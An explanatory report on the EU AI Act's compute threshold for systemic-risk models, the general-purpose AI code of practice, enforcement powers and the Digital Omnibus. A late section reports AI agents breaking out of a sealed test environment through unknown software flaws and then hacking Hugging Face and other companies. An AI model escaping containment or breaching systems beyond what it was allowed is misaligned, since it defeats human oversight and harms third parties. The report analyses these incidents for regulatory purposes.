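The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without reopening the AI Act, and France and Germany have pressed it to choose a higher figure. Legislators settled on 10^25 in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the training compute of leading models had by then been growing by a factor of four to five a year for most of a decade. As that growth continues, a threshold meant for the most advanced models also covers more of the less advanced ones. Raising it would exempt some developers from the duties of the stricter tier, which include testing for severe risks and reporting incidents. Some critics doubt that training compute is a sound way to identify dangerous models at all.

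### The advantages of counting compute

In their study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues give four reasons for using training compute: it tracks capability, it tracks cost, developers know it before release, and outsiders can check it.

Compute is most strongly linked to capability in pre-training. Among 231 language models in data from the research group Epoch AI, those with more training compute were clearly better at predicting text. Post-training weakens the link. Compute only weakly predicts a model's average score across many tasks and is a poor guide to its score on any single task. A regulator who knows a model's compute can guess that it is broadly capable, but not whether it can find software flaws or help someone make a pathogen, which are the hazards the stricter duties address.

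Knowing early that a model will cross the threshold is useful mainly as a warning. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure of crossing it one to three weeks before the main pre-training run begins. There is no model to test at that point, so they propose that developers report again when training ends and once more when the model is final.

For now, the Commission depends heavily on what developers tell it. In principle, a regulator could check their reports by looking for models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, keeping a register of large computing clusters, asking cloud companies for records, or protecting employees who report violations. But it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the authority to demand cloud companies' data, and according to the study, thorough verification probably needs new laws or international agreements.

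A high threshold spares small companies because training a model above it is expensive, but that cost falls as chips improve. Kumar and Manning's forecast uses an estimate that chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP needs fewer than a quarter as many chips after three years. A fixed threshold therefore gradually applies to companies with less money.

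### Two ways to measure, and what to include

Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, developers can estimate training compute from the hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips for its largest Llama 3 model, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Suppose that they ran for 70 days, or about 6.05 × 10^6 seconds, at 40% of that speed:

16,384 × 10^15 × (6.05 × 10^6) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP

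This is close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that the parameter-based formula gives. The 70 days and the 40% are assumptions. Language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed, so even an outsider who knew everything else could put the total anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25.

The hardware-based method includes all the computation the chips did, whatever the training technique, but it cannot separate computation that counts under the law from computation that doesn't. It also misses computation on machines the developer does not control. The parameter-based formula is easier to apply and compare, but it assumes a conventional training process. For 23 models with both kinds of estimate, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

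Erben and colleagues would make developers report both and would classify the model by their geometric mean. Take a model for which the formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware records give 1.26 × 10^25:

√(9 × 10^24 × 1.26 × 10^25) ≈ 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP

The model would be just above the threshold. But the European Commission currently lets providers choose how they estimate compute, so this provider could report the lower figure and stay out of the stricter tier. A factor of 1.4 can change the tier of a model near the threshold, though not of one at 10^26 FLOP.

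Which computation is counted can matter far more. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go, generated its training examples by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed 99.8% of the computation. The study would include the self-play, because the program produced those moves for its own training and they would have been much less useful to a different model.

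By the same reasoning, the study would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic text that other developers could reuse, whereas the Commission counts that compute unless the text is public. Neither position is obviously wrong. Reusable data isn't specific to one model, as the study argues, but a company that spends a large sum on private training text does so to improve its model.

Any definition of cumulative compute will leave gaps, giving developers a reason to improve their models through work it excludes. The definition can also discourage useful research. For instance, when developers merge two separately trained models, the compute may add up while the abilities do not grow in proportion, so a compute threshold could overstate what the merged model can do. The study warns that defining cumulative compute could become "a perpetual regulatory challenge".

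### How many models are above the threshold

About 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Kumar and Manning. LexisNexis names three early ones: OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral AI's Large 2, whose inclusion is important for French policy.

A firm count for 2026 is hard to find, but the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

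Public counts also differ from the number of models under the stricter duties. Several releases by one provider can count as a single model. The European Commission notes that models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act does not cover models that nobody offers in the EU.

To forecast the number of models, Kumar and Manning began with the total amount of computation that the world would devote to AI. Records of notable models suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and use suggested 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times the weight:

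(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They assumed that 40% of this would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running existing models and doing research.

The next step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, all models of a given size together used between 8 and 12.6 times as much compute as all models a tenth as large, so most of the compute went to the largest models. In 2023 the largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it accounted for about 90% of training compute, or 1.22 × 10^26 FLOP. That would be enough for eight models averaging 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

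The forecast also depends on what share of a year's training compute the largest run uses. If it uses half, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it uses 5%, up to twenty can. Gemini Ultra used 37%. Kumar and Manning tried a range of shares and expected more developers to compete at the largest scale in future, which raises the forecast.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast (90% interval) | Median forecast |
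|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 | 165 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45–148 by the end of 2028 | 81 |
| One-tenth of the largest training run so far | – | 6–35 new models a year | 14–16 a year |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows faster each year, because more new models cross it each year and the old ones remain above it. A threshold tied to the largest training run rises as the industry trains larger models, so it covers a similar share of each year's models.

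The exact figures are not very reliable. The authors call their weighting of the two growth rates subjective, and they extrapolate from a pattern that ends in 2023. Their data covers only models notable for reasons such as citations, cost or number of users, so it probably misses some, but it also includes image and video models that may not count as general-purpose. The direction of the forecast is much more reliable, because even its low end is more than three times the 2025 count.

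### Reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. A threshold meant to catch every model with a certain ability should therefore fall over time, while one meant to catch only the leading models should rise. The difference soon becomes enormous. Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and that the largest training runs grow by a factor of four. After two years:

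threshold for the same ability: 10^25 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

threshold for the same position relative to the leaders: 10^25 × 4² = 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

The second figure is 144 times the first, so no technical study can determine where the threshold should be until someone decides what it is for. Erben and colleagues make much the same point, and accept that 10^25 may be reasonable for some purposes.

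The Act leans towards moving the threshold with the most advanced models. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and Article 51(3), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The paragraph gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments to consider. Better algorithms alone would be a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware would be a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford large training runs.

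The problem with raising the threshold to keep pace with the leading models is that a model does not become safer when a rival trains a better one. If a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in 2025, it can still do so in 2028. The study argues that society adapts. Defenders may use newer models to protect against older ones, and institutions may learn to cope with risks that once seemed alarming. This argument is most convincing for software flaws, which companies can often fix once a model has found them, and much less so for biological weapons, because defences against them can take years to build.

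Regulators also have limited staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began. If the unit had to examine the 165 models in the median forecast, it would have between four and five models per person, whereas with 15 models it would have more than two people per model. The comparison is crude, since the 165 would accumulate over several years and the unit need not examine all of them closely. Still, a unit of that size could give each model more attention if there were 15 rather than 165.

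The Commission's limited staff is a practical reason to raise the threshold, but it does not show that the models a higher threshold would exempt are harmless, and the Commission could hire more people instead. It is still a good reason if the Commission would otherwise probably collect safety documents from dozens of companies and read few of them properly. Developers would then bear the cost of compliance without the public getting much protection.

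### A single increase or a moving threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and that it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced. The enforcement authority would review the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models are and how much more efficient training has become.

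Raising the threshold once would not be enough. In April 2025, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered two models, well short of the study's target of 10 to 20. By the end of 2028, the median forecast is 81. A fixed threshold can meet the target only for a while, because the number of models above it keeps growing.

The study's other option is a threshold that moves automatically, for example one set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a company that trained a model with 6 × 10^25 would face the stricter duties. If a competitor then completed a run of 2 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^26 and the company would leave the stricter tier without changing anything.

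A threshold tied to the largest training run so far can only rise, so a company that plans to stay below it will never be caught because of what a competitor does. However, one exceptionally large run could raise the threshold enough to release every other developer at once. The study also suggests following the trend across several leading models, which would reduce that problem. The Commission would need reliable figures for the largest runs, though the notifications it receives under the Act should supply many of them. It is less clear that its power to amend a threshold lets it replace a number with a formula.

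Frequent reviews of a fixed threshold make it harder for developers to plan. Developers plan several years ahead, and a company that expects a decision every six months cannot be sure which duties will apply when its model is ready. This matters less if most reviews leave the threshold unchanged.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP could help developers of open-weight models in two ways. An open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP would leave the stricter tier, unless the Commission classified it there on other grounds, and it could then also qualify for the open-source exemption. Its developer might have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

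More companies that fine-tune other people's models could become providers if the EU raised the threshold, although with much lighter duties. When such a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the amount of fine-tuning compute that makes it a provider depends on the original's tier. If the higher threshold moved the original into the lower tier, that amount would fall from about 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The Commission could prevent this by revising its guidelines at the same time.

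### Efficient models and computation after training

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is usually cited as an example of a company that gets strong results with less compute. It trained its V3 model on a cluster of 2,048 chips, an eighth as many as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. If DeepSeek's chips had run at the same speed as Meta's and for the same 70 days, the total would have been about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used about 20% of the compute for R1, its reasoning model, on post-training and got disproportionately large improvements.

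Some improvements take very little compute by comparison. The research institute AllenAI raised its Tülu 405B model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 by tuning it on pairs of better and worse answers. This used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the model's original training compute. An addition that small would not trigger any plausible compute threshold.

These examples weaken the link between compute and ability but don't break it. Erben and colleagues regard DeepSeek's small cluster as an optimisation in an industry that is still building larger clusters, and note that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build bigger models. Low-compute post-training also seems to need a good pre-trained model. Small models have made impressive gains on particular mathematics tests, but appear less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of problem.

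A more fundamental criticism concerns the computation that a model uses when it answers a question. At two operations per parameter for each token, an answer of 1,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × 1,000 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP

If a model writes 99,000 tokens of reasoning before a 1,000-token answer, it generates a hundred times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone, and its answer to a hard problem may be much better. The compute used to generate these tokens doesn't count as training compute. Two companies could therefore get quite different abilities from the same model, depending on how long they let it work and which tools they give it.

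In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that because of such developments, the idea that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false at the frontier". The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker had gone further in a 2024 paper that, in Ansari's summary, calls compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable and more compute does not always mean more risk.

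This is a strong objection to relying on compute alone, but the Act does not do so. A threshold can serve as a first filter even if it misclassifies some models on both sides. Providers can contest the classification of a harmless model above it, and the Commission can designate a dangerous one below it. Ansari likewise considers training-compute thresholds necessary and useful for a first screening, but not sufficient. The Joint Research Centre study adds that the filter need not be perfect because the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

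This defence, however, depends on how well the designation process works. Providers of models below the threshold don't normally have to notify the Commission, so it must learn about a worrying model from its scientific panel, public tests or complaints. By then the model may already be on the market. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would make this weakness more important, because the Commission would also have to spot worrying models between the current threshold and the new one. Yet an internal Commission note from early 2026 placed further legislation on the systemic-risk criteria among its lower priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission can still use the existing criteria, but better ones would make a higher threshold easier to defend.

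### Capability and reach as alternatives

Companion studies for the Joint Research Centre deal with three other ways to identify systemic risk: tests of capability, safety benchmarks and reach.

Capability tests come closest to measuring what the Act is meant to regulate, because the Act defines its stricter tier by capabilities. They would include an efficient model like DeepSeek's if it performed as well as the leading models, and exempt a large model that performed poorly. But they come too late to give early warning. The results also depend on the instructions, tools and time testers give the model, and a test that separates strong models from weak ones today may be too easy in a year. A company that wants to avoid the stricter duties also has little reason to show its model at its best.

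Safety benchmarks are standard tests for particular hazards, such as whether a model gives useful help with an attack. They are more relevant to the Act's purpose than general mathematics or coding tests. However, a low score may mean that the model lacks the dangerous ability or only that it refuses to use it. The Commission does not let safeguards remove a model from the stricter tier, so a benchmark that measures refusals cannot establish whether a model belongs there.

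A model's reach, or number of users, is relevant to a different kind of risk. A fault in a moderately capable model could do great damage if thousands of companies had built the model into their products. Reach is almost irrelevant to the risk of someone using a model to make weapons, since one capable user may be enough. The reach of an open-weight model may never be known precisely, because anyone can copy it.

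Compute provides an early warning that none of these criteria can, but it cannot replace them. The most workable arrangement is to use compute to decide which developers must report before training, then use test results and user numbers to correct the classification. The Commission could move in that direction without a new law, because Article 51(3) also directs it to supplement the benchmarks and indicators for identifying high-impact capabilities. With a published set of tests, developers above the threshold would know what evidence might release them from the classification, and those below it would know what might lead to designation.

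### Where the Commission's review stands

In a document dated 20 January 2025, before the duties began to apply, the French government urged the Commission to update the threshold and the criteria and indicators for systemic risk by 2 August of that year (Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). It also called for more support for European AI start-ups.

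By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. Bengio has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, so support for a revision was not limited to people who wanted lighter regulation. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act accordingly left the threshold unchanged.

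LexisNexis reported in February that the review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Enforcement began in August with the old threshold, and in September Ansari still listed 10^25 FLOP as the threshold in force.

The scientific panel that advises the Commission on these models held its second regular meeting on 23 November and discussed its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not mention the threshold. The 10^25 threshold therefore appears to remain in place as of early December 2026, with no public date for a decision.

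Reviewing a fixed threshold twice a year would require quick decisions, and the Commission has spent nearly two years on this decision. At the growth rate that Kumar and Manning cite, the leading training runs would grow at least 16-fold in two years. A threshold that follows their size automatically would suit the Commission better, provided that the Commission also has the staff and criteria to designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

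## How the EU rules have worked in practice

Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but does not specify which tests are good enough or when a model is too dangerous to release. Independent experts filled in such details in a code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. For a year from August 2025, the Commission helped companies comply and could not fine them. It gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, shortly after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations.

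### The code of practice, chapter by chapter

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* divides the code into three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model, and the safety and security chapter is for the few providers of models with systemic risk.

The transparency chapter is mainly a form where the provider enters the information it must keep for the AI Office and downstream companies. This saves a small company from having to work out what adequate documentation looks like.

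The copyright chapter sets out what a copyright policy should contain. Many developers collect training text with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. According to the chapter's text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls. They also promise to respect machine-readable signals by which a website reserves its rights, and to exclude sites that European courts or authorities have found to infringe copyright persistently on a commercial scale. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) adds that another measure addresses the risk that the finished model reproduces protected works in its answers.

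The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is far longer and sets out ten commitments. The first is to write a safety framework, which explains how the developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. The developer must complete this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

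### One risk from identification to release

The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For example, a signatory whose model is unusually good at writing code must assess the risk of cyberattacks even if its staff consider that risk small.

The developer starts by writing scenarios, such as a criminal gang using the model to find flaws in hospital software. It gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts. Then it tests the model with standard tasks and with open-ended attempts to find unexpected abilities. The testers must try to bring out everything the model can do.

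Next, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A label such as "moderate" is enough, but the developer may also use ranges. With invented figures, a 1–4% yearly chance of an attack that causes €500 million to €2 billion of damage gives an expected yearly loss of:

0.01 × €500 million = €5 million, up to 0.04 × €2 billion = €80 million

The upper figure is 16 times the lower one. An estimate this wide can show that a risk deserves attention, but is hardly enough to decide whether to release the model.

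The decision depends more on the risk tiers defined in the developer's framework. Tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. For example, a model might enter the developer's highest cyber tier when it completes 50% of a set of simulated attacks on well-defended networks, and the new model might complete 45%. The developer must also apply a safety margin, since tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and users can defeat its safeguards. A margin of ten percentage points lowers the threshold to 40%, which the new model exceeds.

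If that tier is unacceptable under the framework without further protection, the developer cannot release the model as it stands. The developer might restrict the model to vetted customers, filter requests and block accounts that appear to belong to attackers. It must then repeat the assessment, and may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

The developer must give the AI Office a report by the day of release, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results. In some cases the developer may send an interim version by that day and the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval at any step, and may release the model to the public before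 any official has read about it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must fix it in advance, so that they cannot adjust it when a release is due. A developer under commercial pressure could still relax a risk tier, because companies may revise their frameworks if they record what they changed and why, and show the AI Office the new version.

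Providers' duties continue after a model's release. The full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents involving a model: two days for a grave disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Providers also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed.

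Several provisions limit the burden on developers. Small companies may give less detail in their reports. Developers can skip parts of the process for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed. They need not protect a model against theft if a more capable open-weight model is available, since a thief would gain nothing. They must protect other models at least against insiders and against a group comparable to about ten experienced hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. The chapter's drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers to fall under it, though the number depends on the threshold review.

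### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories to the whole code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had hoped to spare from binding duties. No major Chinese developer is on the list. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that Google signed while warning that parts of the rules could have unintended consequences. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the other parts of the rules "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach.

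Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint has some basis, because the Act lets a company's own staff do all the testing, whereas a signatory must bring in independent evaluators or justify not doing so. The drafters would reply that Article 55 already requires up-to-date methods, and that these now include outside testing. Meta does not have to follow the code's measures, but all its legal duties under the Act still apply.

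Signatories of the code get a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU rules. The European Commission promises them less paperwork and more legal certainty, and they belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. According to the Commission, companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code is voluntary, but even a company that refuses to sign will probably have to study it closely.

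### Why following the code is not proof of compliance

Samwald and colleagues state in the code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could carry out every measure and the Commission could still find that it had broken the law.

Under Articles 53 and 55, only a harmonised standard can give a company a presumption of conformity, which means that one that follows the standard counts as complying with the duties it covers unless someone shows otherwise. The European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then recognises them in the EU's Official Journal. EU rules on toys and machinery use the same arrangement, and manufacturers there generally rely on standards rather than interpret the law themselves.

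As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standard for general-purpose models. It may be right to wait, because a standard written now could lock in tests that will be useless in two years. Standards also take a long time to produce. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in 2023, and their late arrival became one of the main reasons for postponing the rules that depended on them. Without a standard for general-purpose models, the code will remain providers' best protection for some time. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is strongest here, although companies that have not signed the code have even less certainty.

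### A year of cooperation

In the year before enforcement began, the AI Office received information from providers and discussed with them how they could better handle systemic risks, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* presents these dialogues as still the AI Office's preferred tool, with formal powers for when they are not enough.

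This period suited companies that needed time and officials who were still learning how developers work. Its weakness became clear in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about automated hacking and the Commission had no power to demand access to it. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, gave the Commission access to a new model. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic did offer the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, but officials depended on each company's goodwill. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

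### Powers and fines since August 2026

The AI Office can now require a provider to hand over documents and other information. If that information is insufficient, or the scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the right to demand access to the model as the most significant part of this power, because it covers source code as well as APIs.

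The Commission can then order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the EU market, and it can impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) warns that giving inaccurate information or refusing access can trigger enforcement. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must let the company see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings. These requirements come from procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

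The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

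The rule on fines is harsh on small companies. The Act's general article on penalties caps fines for small firms at the lower of the two amounts, but that article covers AI systems, and the 2024 text contains no such concession for model providers. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would struggle to defend in court a fine larger than a start-up's annual revenue. Investors may still take the possibility of such a fine into account.

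For a large company, losing access to the market could hurt more than a fine. If the company with a turnover of €10 billion earned a quarter of it in the EU from products built on one model, withdrawing that model for two months would cost:

€2.5 billion × 2/12 ≈ €417 million

That is well above its maximum fine of €300 million. Withdrawal would also harm the companies that had built on the model, which gives the Commission a reason to use this power rarely.

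### The Draghi report and the Digital Omnibus

While companies were preparing for these rules, pressure grew to loosen them. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had published *The future of European competitiveness* in September 2024 at the Commission's request. He argued that the EU had fallen behind the United States in productivity largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and that regulation was one obstacle for innovative companies. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above a compute threshold. He also counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states.

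The count gives an idea of how much law a growing company has to deal with, but it doesn't measure what any one law costs. Draghi also blamed a fragmented single market, scarce risk capital and expensive energy, and repealing the AI Act would fix none of them. He gave more specific advice in a September 2025 speech, calling for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or health care, until the drawbacks were better understood. He also said that the code of practice had clarified responsibilities.

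EU legislators took roughly that approach in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament voted for the agreed text on 16 June 2026, and Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Omnibus postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for high-risk systems built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

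Model providers gained little. Their duties remained in place, and so did the date on which the Commission could start to enforce them. The changes that affect them are mostly at the edges:

- The AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so a developer with a popular chatbot deals mainly with one regulator for both. National authorities keep some exceptions, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.
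- Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video received more time to add machine-readable labels to the output of systems already on the market.
- Measures to support innovation now also favour small mid-caps, companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

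The main relief therefore went to companies that make or use AI systems for sensitive purposes. Europe has many more of these companies than developers of large models, so the relief may help European industry more than a concession to developers would have. It also means that, until the end of 2027, developers have new duties while companies that put their models to high-risk uses have few new ones. Laufer and colleagues warned against regulating only developers, but existing law on product safety, data protection and discrimination limits the problem because it applies whether or not a company uses AI.

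### The escaped agents and the first requests

The AI Office began enforcing the rules with a small staff. Its evaluation unit has 36 people and can draw on colleagues elsewhere in the office, but Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The experts who wrote the safety and security chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit alone, along with higher pay and faster recruitment. The office is also supported by an advisory panel of 60 independent experts, most of whom have other jobs.

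The EU rules faced their first test before the powers to enforce them took effect. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed testing environment by themselves, using previously unknown software flaws. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) reports that the models then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests.

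An official said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. This suggests the year of cooperation was useful, since officials had contacts in place and did not learn of them from the news. It does not show that the companies met the code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission's first formal step was to send information requests in August to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot escape.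 The unit had 36 evaluators, about one for each company that received a request.

The AI Office then sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarised in October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Effects in the EU could matter legally because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel.

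On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which people familiar with the plans said could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of early December, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation of either company over these incidents. It was nonetheless close to a first case about four months after its powers began, which is quick for an EU regulator.

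### Whether the Act reaches models before release

The incidents happened during testing, so any case against the two companies will have to address the exclusions for research and testing. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that these exclusions prevent the Commission from acting on the incidents. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

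Article 2(6) should not help a commercial developer much, because a model that a company intends to sell, or already uses to write its own software, does not exist solely for science.

Article 2(8) is a better defence, but it covers only testing done before a model is released. OpenAI's more powerful model was unreleased, so testing it looks like just the activity that legislators meant to exclude. GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case for OpenAI because the exclusion would not apply if the model was already on the EU market at the time.

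The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data. An agent that breaks into another company's servers has clearly reached the real world, but an unplanned escape fits that definition poorly.

The Commission's best argument comes from Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The Commission counts a provider's later versions as part of the same model, so duties that began with a released version would extend to an unreleased one derived from it, but less easily to a model from a new pre-training run. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to write frameworks that take account of the models they are developing. A breach could be useful evidence, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the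 Act. The duties already applied when both incidents took place, but the Commission could not yet impose fines, and the companies may well raise this in their defence.

The AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer uses only in-house and outside the EU. An American company might, for example, finish a powerful model and, instead of selling it, spend six months using it to write code for its next product. This is ordinary commercial work, so the research exclusions fit it poorly, and it is not clearly one of the inessential internal uses that Recital 97 exempts. But Article 2(1) applies to companies that place AI systems on the EU market or put them into service there, which includes a company's own use. For models, the article refers only to placing on the market. A developer that runs its unreleased model only in California may have done neither in the EU.

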